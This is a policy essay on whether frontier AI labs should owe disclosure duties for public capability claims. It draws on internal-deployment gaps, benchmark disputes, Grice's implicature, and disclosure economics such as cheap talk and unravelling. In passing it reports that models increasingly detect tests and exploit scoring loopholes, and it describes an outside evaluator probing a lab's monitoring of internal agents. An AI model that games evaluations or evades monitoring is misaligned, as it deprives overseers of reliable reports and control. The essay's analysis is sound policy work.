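# Should frontier AI labs have disclosure duties for the capability claims they make in public?

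## What labs say in public and what a disclosure duty is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the strongest in existence. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also train large models. A capability claim is any public statement, explicit or implied, about what a lab's model can do or will soon do. Labs make these claims often, in technical papers with tables of test scores, in interviews, at product launches, and in short social media posts, occasionally about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

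A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to reveal information. Food makers, for example, must print ingredients on the packet, and companies on the stock market must publish their accounts. The question for frontier labs is whether making a capability claim about a model should oblige them to publish their evidence, tell everyone at the same moment, record their tests in advance or report to a regulator. Much of the difficulty comes from the weeks or months in which a model exists but only its maker can use it.

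### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in a series of overlapping stages. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process this data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model has learned the patterns in the data. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a program can confirm as correct. They alternate between refining and testing the model until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they build a system around the model by adding a chat window, filters, web access, and "scaffolding",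 software that lets the model plan ahead and act on a computer. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

The meaning of a capability claim depends on how the lab ran the model. Scaffolding, the software built around a model, can raise performance. So can extra computing power during use, which lets the model work through many intermediate steps before it answers. A lab that announces that its new model has solved a hard problem may be describing the model alone, or the model with elaborate scaffolding and an enormous computing budget. A customer who buys ordinary access may get neither the scaffolding nor the budget.

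Deployment, when people start using a system for real work, can be internal (by the lab's own staff) or external (by customers or the public). Internal use usually comes first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects the known intervals between the two. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before the public did. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, which is the only firm figure for that model, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws in software, from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on April 7, and even then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A 2026 revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's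 GPT-5.5 to the models that appear to have had a period of internal use.

An unreleased model is one that a lab has trained and may be using every day but has not offered to the public. Some may never be released. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but their reasoning is easy to follow, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to a lab if its rivals do not have it. One participant expected labs never to sell the strong model itself, only cheaper models trained to imitate it. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including commercial need, leaks by insiders and "a culture of boasting about capabilities".

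### Benchmarks, evaluations and system cards

Labs back many of their claims with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The most familiar kind is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. RE-Bench consists of problems in AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro of problems in software engineering. Other evaluations are more like experiments. Anthropic tested how far Mythos Preview could help someone with virology protocols by comparing people who had a version of it without safety filters with people who had the older Opus 4.6 and people who had no AI help.

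An accurate benchmark score can still give readers a wrong idea of a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks of long, complicated tasks are hard to run reliably and depend on careful choices of method, and that the best models may be nearing the maximum score on some of them, where scores no longer distinguish between models. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release results often overstate how useful a system will be, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the scoring.

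A lab usually publishes its results in a system card, a report released with a new model that covers its test scores, known risks and safeguards. System cards are the best public source on most frontier models. The February date for Mythos Preview, for example, comes from one. But the lab writes the card, picks most of the tests and decides when to publish. When an executive makes a claim in an interview a month before the launch, readers don't yet have a card to check it against.

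### Why outsiders depend on the lab's word

Once a model is on sale, anyone with some money and time can rerun a benchmark and compare the result with the lab's figure. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that public scrutiny creates at least some accountability for released systems, since companies often fix problems that become visible, and that internal deployment removes this check completely.

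Outsiders can partly check some claims about unreleased models. In 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, at the level of a human gold medallist. Any competent mathematician can check the written proofs without access to the model, but the proofs don't show how many attempts it made, how much computing power it used, or how well it would do on next year's problems. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made the company's staff four times as productive on average. To test that figure, an outsider would need the model, the staff and Anthropic's way of measuring productivity.

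Labs sometimes give outside evaluators access to their systems. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to GPT-5 before release, and Charnock and colleagues report that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes have had similar access to some safeguards. These arrangements have produced real findings, but they depend on the lab's consent, and the lab chooses the evaluators, the dates and the scope.

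### Truth, timing and checking

Complaints about capability claims often mix three questions: whether the claim is true, whether everyone heard it at once, and whether anyone can check it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Anthropic's productivity figure may be accurate, and anybody could read it once it was public, but no outsider could have shown it to be wrong. If a lab exaggerates the score of a model that it puts on sale the same morning, the claim is false, but everyone hears it together and independent testers may expose it within days. If a chief executive mentions a correct score to a dozen investors over a private dinner, the claim is true, but people who were not there have a grievance because they were not told at the same time.

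A legal remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Rules against misleading statements address truth. Regulation FD, a US securities rule from 2000, addresses timing by barring companies from giving important news to favoured investors first, but it doesn't cover an exaggeration made to everyone at once. Checking requires verification, meaning a review by someone other than the claim's author who has enough access to find the claim false. Registration also helps with checking, because a lab would record a test and its measure of success before the results are known, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

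A small example of the timing problem came in June 2026, when OpenAI sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, a confidential draft of the document that a company must file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI explained in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) why it announced the submission: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

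### Which labs answer to stock market rules

Regulation FD applies only to companies that report to the SEC, mostly those with shares on a US exchange. Until the middle of 2026, the only labs it covered belonged to much larger businesses, namely Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta. Earlier that year, SpaceX had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*. It raised about $75 billion. Anthropic followed on November 19 and broke SpaceX's IPO record by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

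OpenAI is still private. It warned in June that a listing "may be a while", and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman cited safety, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to list with so much unsettled. On December 2, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) gave a less flattering explanation, drawing on reports in the *Financial Times*: the market's scepticism, and Anthropic's listing in particular, had pushed OpenAI's date to the first half of 2027. Both reasons may have played a part.

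OpenAI, meanwhile, needs private money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by December it had come down to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. What it says about its models is presumably part of how it persuades investors. But a confidential draft does not make a company an SEC-reporting one, so Regulation FD does not yet apply to OpenAI, although the general ban on securities fraud does, since that covers private companies too. In December 2026, telling a roomful of investors about an unreleased model could therefore put Anthropic in breach of Regulation FD, but not OpenAI.

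### The five parts of a disclosure duty

Proposals to make labs "more transparent" are hard to judge without details. Any disclosure duty has five parts, and a product recall illustrates all five. Suppose a company selling space heaters in the United States learns that some of them catch fire.

| Part | What it settles | The faulty heater |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event brings the duty into force | The company receives information that reasonably points to a dangerous defect |
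| Content | What the company must reveal | The product, the fault, the known injuries and, in the recall notice, how to get a repair or refund |
| Recipient | Who must receive it | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, then buyers and the public |
| Deadline | How soon | 24 hours for the report to the Commission |
| Penalty | What happens if the company fails | Fines, and possible prosecution for wilful violations |

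This duty is triggered by what the company learns, even if it never advertised the heater as safe. A duty built on capability claims would instead start from something the lab chose to say.

The other parts of a disclosure duty can vary just as much. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose how their internal models relate to the public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks, and what share of the lab's computing power they use. Some disclosures could go to regulators or trusted third parties instead of the public. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs describe their defences against disloyal employees only in a confidential annex for regulators, because those employees could use a published version as a guide. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators or trusted third parties, because exact figures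 on computing power could reveal a lab's strategy or prompt its rivals to speed up.

Lawmakers have so far tied disclosure duties to a schedule, the use or release of a model, or an accident, rather than to public claims. California's SB 53, New York's closely similar RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all take this approach. Under SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, a developer must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes an older state requirement that developers post documentation about training data when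 they make a generative AI system available to Californians. Charnock and colleagues propose similar triggers, with new benchmark scores due at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

A lab's public claim about what its model can do does not trigger any of the reporting duties in these three frameworks. They are the leading rules written for frontier labs, but not the only AI legislation, and a bill in another legislature could create such a duty. The closest existing model is Regulation FD, under which a statement does trigger a duty, but only when a company has made it to a select few, and the company must then share it with everyone else.

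## What counts as a capability claim, and when a hint is one

Before public claims can trigger a disclosure duty, lawmakers have to decide which statements count. The definition of a capability claim covers implied statements as well as explicit ones. It includes a table of benchmark scores, a chief executive's remark in an interview and a researcher's cryptic post. Outsiders can check some of these much more easily than others.

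### From test scores to denials

Measured results are the easiest capability claims to check. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of benchmark scores, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, also published results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, but 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes.

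OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned in a footnote that Astra had used different software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the older model had used the standard software, so the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with that software against 7.8%. The news site admitted that its own launch story had left this out. OpenAI's comparison was misleading, but outsiders could correct it because the benchmark's owner had run the tests and published the conditions.

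A demonstration shows that a model did something at least once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video OpenAI gave reporters, in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Forlini (2026) called the interaction "seamless, albeit staged" in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, and OpenAI noted that the clips on its launch page were edited excerpts. Viewers couldn't tell how often the model had failed at the same tasks, though customers could find out a few days later by trying the tasks themselves.

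Outsiders can't check claims about a model that hasn't been released. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke to Big Technology, whose *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported that a coming model nicknamed "Spud" would be better at solving "much harder problems". The day before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". OpenAI may well have had test results to support both statements, but it offered only its word.

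Forecasts are harder still, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In January 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could work as "a sort of midlevel engineer". Anyone could check the forecast at the end of the year, although "probably" and "sort of" left room to dispute whether it had come true. Altman has written that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive in "a few thousand days", which could mean five years or fourteen.

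A hint is a capability claim made indirectly, so that its author can deny having made it. A denial is a statement that the lab lacks some ability. OpenAI's staff made both kinds of statement within a few weeks.

### The teasers of January 2025

In January 2025, the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer wrote that he missed "doing AI research back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took this to suggest that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. Colleagues also posted teasers, and outsiders based theories on them. The writer Gwern Branwen cited the "almost euphorically" optimistic mood of OpenAI's staff as a sign that the company might be close to AI that improves itself. Nolan's *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025) described how some fans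 concluded that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

On Friday, January 17, Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, complained of "lots of vague AI hype on social media" and added that the company had not achieved superintelligence. That Sunday, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". It also said that Altman would brief US officials privately on January 30, and that several OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked". On Monday, Altman responded, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He promised "some very cool stuff" but told followers to cut their expectations "100x".

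McAleer's remark was a hint, and Brown and Altman issued denials. The New American's *The AI Deep State?*, relaying another outlet's report, described a demonstration of an unreleased AI agent at the briefing. The briefing still wasn't a capability claim under the definition, because it wasn't public. If it was unfair to anyone, that was because some people were told before others. The Axios article was public, but Axios wrote it. If OpenAI had authorised an insider to talk, the article contained a capability claim by OpenAI, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done so.

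Altman's denial was also narrower than it looked, because it covered only the rumour that OpenAI had built AGI. McAleer had suggested that OpenAI knew how to build superintelligence, and neither Altman nor Brown took that back. Nolan noted that Altman had said in a blog post that same month that he was confident OpenAI could build AGI in the traditional sense.

Denials are hard to check. One working system would refute "nor have we built it", but an outsider could confirm that denial only by examining every model OpenAI had. Nobody can check "100x", since expectations have no unit.

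### How a post communicates what it does not state

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab posts from a personal account: "We saw a result tonight that changes our timelines." In AI circles, "timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some level, usually AGI. The researcher hasn't mentioned the lab, a model or a test, but many readers will still conclude that the lab's unreleased model has done something remarkable and that AGI is closer than they thought.

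The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people draw such conclusions. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the ordinary meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates", or conveys by saying it. Grice assumed that people in conversation cooperate. They normally try to give as much information as the occasion needs, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these expectations, the listener looks for a further thought that would make the remark sensible.

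Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Because the teacher knows the student well and knows that the employer wants to hear about philosophy, the employer infers that the teacher thinks the student is no good at it and prefers not to say so in writing.

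Readers of the timelines post can reason in much the same way. The author works at a frontier lab and chose to tell the public about a result, so it is probably a result about AI and probably a big one. "Tonight" suggests news from inside the lab. Researchers rarely rush to announce that progress is slower than they had hoped, so the timelines have presumably become shorter. The author posts knowing that followers will reason this way.

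Two features of Grice's account matter for a disclosure rule. First, an implicature can be false when the words are true, and the speaker can cancel it. The researcher could explain the next morning that the result came from a rival's paper, that "our" meant a group of friends, or that the timelines had become longer. None of these explanations contradicts the post. Second, an implicature can be indeterminate. If several thoughts would make a remark sensible, the speaker has conveyed something like "one of these". The post could mean that the lab's model proved a theorem or designed a better training method, or that an ordinary training run went unusually well. An official who demanded the evidence for the post would first have to pick one of these readings.

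Confidentiality makes hints from labs even harder to interpret. In another of Grice's examples, someone asked where a friend lives answers "Somewhere in the South of France", and the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. A lab researcher may be vague for the same reason, or may know every detail but have promised not to share it. Followers who want to believe in a breakthrough can treat the vagueness as evidence of one.

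People draw implicatures even from speakers they have reason to distrust, so readers can draw them from lab employees who have a product to promote and may not be cooperating with their readers. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, a study of how American voters interpreted statements by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, cites work on courtroom questioning, where the two sides are openly adversaries and still understand what the other implies.

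Some evidence also suggests that the public holds speakers to what they imply. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, gave 507 people short stories in which a speaker left a listener with a false belief. In one, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he says he went to the laundry room. She later learns that he was there with another woman, Sara. Some participants read that Tommy and Thelma were a couple, which gave him a motive to mislead her, and others read that they were brother and sister. Some also read a denial, in which Tommy said he had only meant that he was helping Sara with the washing machine.

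A motive to mislead multiplied the odds of a harsher blame rating by about 1.9. The denial had no significant effect. In a second experiment, however, participants reinterpreted the original remark more readily than the researchers expected once they learned that its apparent meaning was false, whether or not the speaker had a motive to mislead. People may thus accept that a speaker meant something else and still blame the speaker for the confusion. The experiments used stories about friends and couples, and moral blame is very different from legal liability, but the results are a reason not to treat deniability as a complete excuse and to keep implied claims in the definition.

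### "AGI achieved" and the "AGI era"

An explicit statement can be as unclear as a hint if its main word has no fixed meaning. In December 2024, days after the full release of OpenAI's model o1, the OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that "in my opinion" the company had already achieved AGI. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, noted that Kazemi defined the term as "better than most humans at most tasks", rather than "better than any human at any task". This definition made the claim more modest. It also made the claim easier to test, because o1 was already on sale and anyone could compare it with people on a list of tasks, although Kazemi didn't provide one.

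Brockman made a more prominent statement at the launch of Astra, telling reporters, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Taken literally, the first sentence is about whether a feeling is reasonable, and it could be true even if Astra fell well short of AGI. Brockman also told the reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide about Astra. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) kept the distinction and reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. TNW's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), dropped most of the hedges. OpenAI's launch page did not call Astra AGI.

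Even without the hedges, it would be hard to say what evidence could prove Brockman wrong, because definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI once defined it as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, while TNW gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". ARC Prize requires a system to be able to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

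### Whether a warning is a capability claim

Labs also warn the public that their models are dangerous, and there is a good case for treating these warnings as capability claims. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on risky models. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the announcement was a claim about what Astra can do. OpenAI supported it with results. On a test built from software flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39%, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

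Some critics even regard warnings as advertising. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram recalls that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called this "business negging", after the habit of flirting by insult. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw this as part of a "scare, hype, release" routine that dates back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

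Many warnings, however, don't attribute any ability to any model. Altman's remark that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" fits almost any outcome. The forum essay *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that labs prefer such warnings because listing many possible risks without committing to specifics sounds responsible to worried readers and can't be held against the lab later. Other warnings are mainly about the limits of the lab's own oversight, such as OpenAI's disclosure that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A lab that had to file evidence after every warning might also warn less often.

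Whether a warning counts as a capability claim should depend on its content. "Our model can break into a hardened browser" is a capability claim whether the lab is boasting or frightened, whatever the critics suspect about its motives. "AI may soon be dangerous" is not one, because it isn't about a lab's model.

### Four tests for a trigger

A statement can be a capability claim and still be a poor trigger for a legal duty. To enforce the duty, an official needs to know who owes it, what exactly the lab has claimed, what evidence would bear on the claim, and why the matter is worth anyone's time. Each of these needs supplies a test:

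- Attribution: the statement comes from the lab, or from someone whose words the lab has authorised or adopted.
- Specificity: some state of affairs would make the statement false. Courts already disregard "puffery", praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.
- Evidence: records or tests could settle the question. The evidence may be in the lab's hands alone, since otherwise every claim about an unreleased model would escape.
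- Consequence: the statement could affect a decision by an investor, a customer, a rival, a government or someone else.

The table applies the tests to the invented post and the real statements.

| Statement | Attribution | Specificity | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented timelines post | Doubtful | No | Only if the lab identifies the result | Possible |
| McAleer on superintelligence | Doubtful | Barely | No agreed test | Possible |
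| Altman: "nor have we built it" | Yes | Depends on the definition of AGI | Partly, with access to every model | Yes |
| Altman: "100x" | Yes | No | No | Possible |
| Kazemi: AGI achieved | Doubtful | Partly, by his own definition | Partly, since o1 was on sale | Slight |
| Brockman: "AGI era" | Yes | No | No | Possible |
| OpenAI: Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

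It is doubtful that the timelines post counts as the lab's, because the researcher used a personal account. The word "we" and the researcher's job suggest it speaks for the lab, but a rule that made labs answer for every employee's account would conflict with employees' freedom to speak. The post would pass more clearly if the lab's official account shared it or if the researcher were the chief executive. Brockman's statement passes despite the word "personally", because he is OpenAI's president and was speaking at an OpenAI briefing.

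Posts by outsiders raise the same problem. Suppose an investor with early access to an unnamed model posts that the future has arrived. Readers can't tell whether the lab encouraged the post or the investor is simply excited. The lab would be responsible for the praise only if it had asked for the post or later adopted it, as OpenAI did when it printed compliments from early testers on Astra's launch page.

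How much a claim matters depends on the circumstances as much as on the wording. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose some access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, so Altman's denial concerned a commercially important question. Kazemi's opinion could not trigger the clause, because only a declaration by the board could do that. The timelines post might matter a good deal if its author worked at Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026.

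The post is weakest on specificity. If the researcher had written "Our next model scored 90% on FrontierMath tonight", naming a well-known mathematics benchmark, the lab's logs could show whether the claim was true. A rule that required all four tests would cover that version but not the original, which would give labs a reason to prefer vague statements, the kind least useful to outsiders.

### Jokes, rumours and deliberate signals

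Lawmakers could try to close this gap by covering hints expressly, but they would need a way to recognise them. If officials went by the wording, they would catch jokes. In September 2023, an anonymous account posted "AGI has been achieved internally", and a week later Altman repeated the sentence on Reddit, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* recounts. He soon edited the comment to say he was "just memeing", according to DailyAI. On its face, this was a bolder claim than anything OpenAI's staff posted in January 2025. Language Log's *More AI satire* reproduces a parody of the labs' publicity in which Google DeepMind has simulated a rat's brain that can solve four-dimensional chess. If a DeepMind employee had posted that line, an official who went by the wording would have had to ask for evidence of the simulation.

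Audience reaction would be a poor test for officials to use instead, because audiences react to almost anything. In August 2026, an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) described how followers took the post as a clue to Astra's release date, and some used numerology to work it out. Under that test, OpenAI might have owed the public evidence for a claim its followers had imagined.

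Neither approach would catch a carefully indirect hint. A lab that wanted to start a rumour could brief a journalist anonymously or let a talkative investor try the model, or an employee could post a single well-timed emoji. The audience would understand the hint, but the official would have no statement by the lab to assess.

A lighter duty might suit hints better than a demand for evidence. When a hint spreads widely, the lab would have to state publicly whether it stands behind the common reading. If it did, the hint would become an explicit claim, and the four tests would apply. If it didn't, it would have to disavow that reading, as Altman did voluntarily in January 2025. This would be little work for one post, but the work would grow quickly with thousands of employees and an audience that looks for hidden meanings in what they post. The public would also have to take the lab's answer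 on trust, and a careful answer might, like Altman's, deny the rumour without withdrawing the original hint.

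## Why labs hint, and how accurate their claims have been

A duty to back up capability claims, or to disavow hints, is worth having only if labs would otherwise leave people with false beliefs. Economists have studied the general question of when someone with private information will share it honestly since the 1980s. Their answer depends mainly on whether the listener can check what the speaker says.

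### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be checked by the listener. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker wants the listener to believe things are better than they are.

Suppose a model's true ability could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The lab wants the public to rate the model 10 points too high, but no higher, because customers who expect too much will cancel. If the public believed exact figures, a lab with a model at 60 would announce 70, so the public, knowing this, doesn't believe them. But it can believe a lab that only calls its model "weak" or "strong", with the border at 30. On hearing "strong", the public assumes 65, midway between 30 and 100, and on hearing "weak" it assumes 15. A lab whose model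 is exactly at 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer one word. Every other lab does better with the word that accurately describes its model.

A lab can convey less the more it wants to exaggerate. Once it wants to exaggerate by 25 points, the border reaches zero, every lab says "strong", and the public learns nothing. The public also learns nothing from a lab that simply wants the highest possible rating. By this reasoning, the invented timelines post should persuade nobody, since a lab with nothing to show could publish the same words. Yet in January 2025, similar posts helped convince some readers that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The basic theory doesn't account for the people in real audiences who take hints at face value.

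### Why labs publish bad scores, and when they don't

A lab's incentives change when it can publish a result that others can check. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies in this position will reveal almost everything without any law. Suppose everyone knows that each lab has a score, and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, but only the lab knows its own. If all the labs stay silent, the public rates each one at 50, the average. The labs above 50 therefore publish. The public now infers that a silent lab scored below 50 and rates it at 25, so the labs above 25 publish too. This continues until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process "unravelling".

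The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that whatever a company discloses is true, for instance because an auditor vouches for it (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). The second, which Dye (2017) emphasises in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, is that buyers know when a seller is withholding information.

Well-known benchmarks for released models come fairly close to meeting both. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reported a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, next to 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also included a composite index on which Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Omitting these results would have gained OpenAI little, because readers would have noticed and outsiders could run the tests once the model was on sale. Labs have more freedom to omit obscure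 benchmarks.

The second assumption usually fails for an unreleased model, because outsiders may not know that the model exists, let alone that the lab has tested it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold news that would move the share price, even when disclosing it wouldn't harm the business. Economists took from this work the explanation that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

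A worked case shows how much silence this allows. Scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, but there is now an even chance that a lab has no result at all. The public would rate a lab without a result at 50. Let x be the score below which labs stay silent, written as a fraction of 100. The silent labs are then a mixture:

- Half of all labs have no result, and the public would rate them at 1/2 on average.
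- A further x/2 of all labs have a result below x, and these results average x/2.

The public can't tell the two groups apart, so it assumes every silent lab has the average score of both groups combined, which is (1 + x²) / (2 + 2x). A lab that scored exactly x does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal x. That gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, and x is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so labs that score below about 41 out of 100 stay silent.

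With 1,000 labs, 500 have no result and about 207 have a result below 41.4, averaging 20.7. The average for all 707 silent labs is 41.4. A lab that scored 30 therefore gains 11 points by staying silent, while a lab that scored 45 does better to publish. Some of the gain comes from labs that really have no result, which the public now rates at 41 instead of 50.

The threshold depends on how likely a lab is to have no result. If only one lab in ten lacked a result, the threshold would fall to about 24. If the public knew which labs had run the test, unravelling would resume, even without a rule forcing labs to reveal their scores.

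Another obstacle Smith's lectures cover is that disclosure can hurt the company that does it. A lab that publishes a remarkable score may alert its rivals to a promising method, so even a good result may stay secret. A legal duty wouldn't necessarily end this secrecy. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, models companies that already have such a duty but still decide whether to comply by weighing the benefits and the penalty if they are caught.

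### What a hint adds, and for whom

In this model, a lab can only publish a checkable score or stay silent. A hint gives it a third option. Suppose, for illustration, that a hint would persuade enough readers to rate a lab at 60. A lab that scored 30 would then prefer hinting to silence, and a lab that scored 50 would prefer hinting to publishing. Effective hints can therefore replace evidence as well as silence. Readers would presumably stop believing a lab if the capabilities it hinted at kept failing to appear, but deniability slows this loss of trust because nobody can show that a particular hint was false.

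Labs also hint at good results when they need months to make a model safe and cheap enough to sell, or when they want to keep their methods from rivals. Labs with no results can post the same words, so readers can't tell which labs have strong ones.

Hinting at unreleased models can help a lab win over investors, recruits, customers and officials. In late 2026, investors were deciding whether OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion, based partly on models they couldn't try. Researchers want to work where the next breakthrough will happen, although many of them can ask friends inside the lab. Customers who expect a much better model within a few months may put off signing with a competitor. Officials, who award contracts and write rules, may be more willing to listen to a company that seems to be ahead. A vague hint can reach all of these people at once, and each can read into it what matters to them.

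None of this shows that a particular employee hinted in order to raise money. Some are just excited. Hype can also hurt a lab, since customers who expect AGI will be disappointed with a better chatbot. Altman's request in January 2025 that followers cut their expectations "100x" suggests that he saw this problem. Finding out whether these incentives produce false claims requires checking the labs' past claims.

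### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath score

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, an unreleased model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on the benchmark, and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power during use.

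OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch report. Someone who chose o3 because of the December figure would have found that it solved fewer than half as many of these problems as expected.

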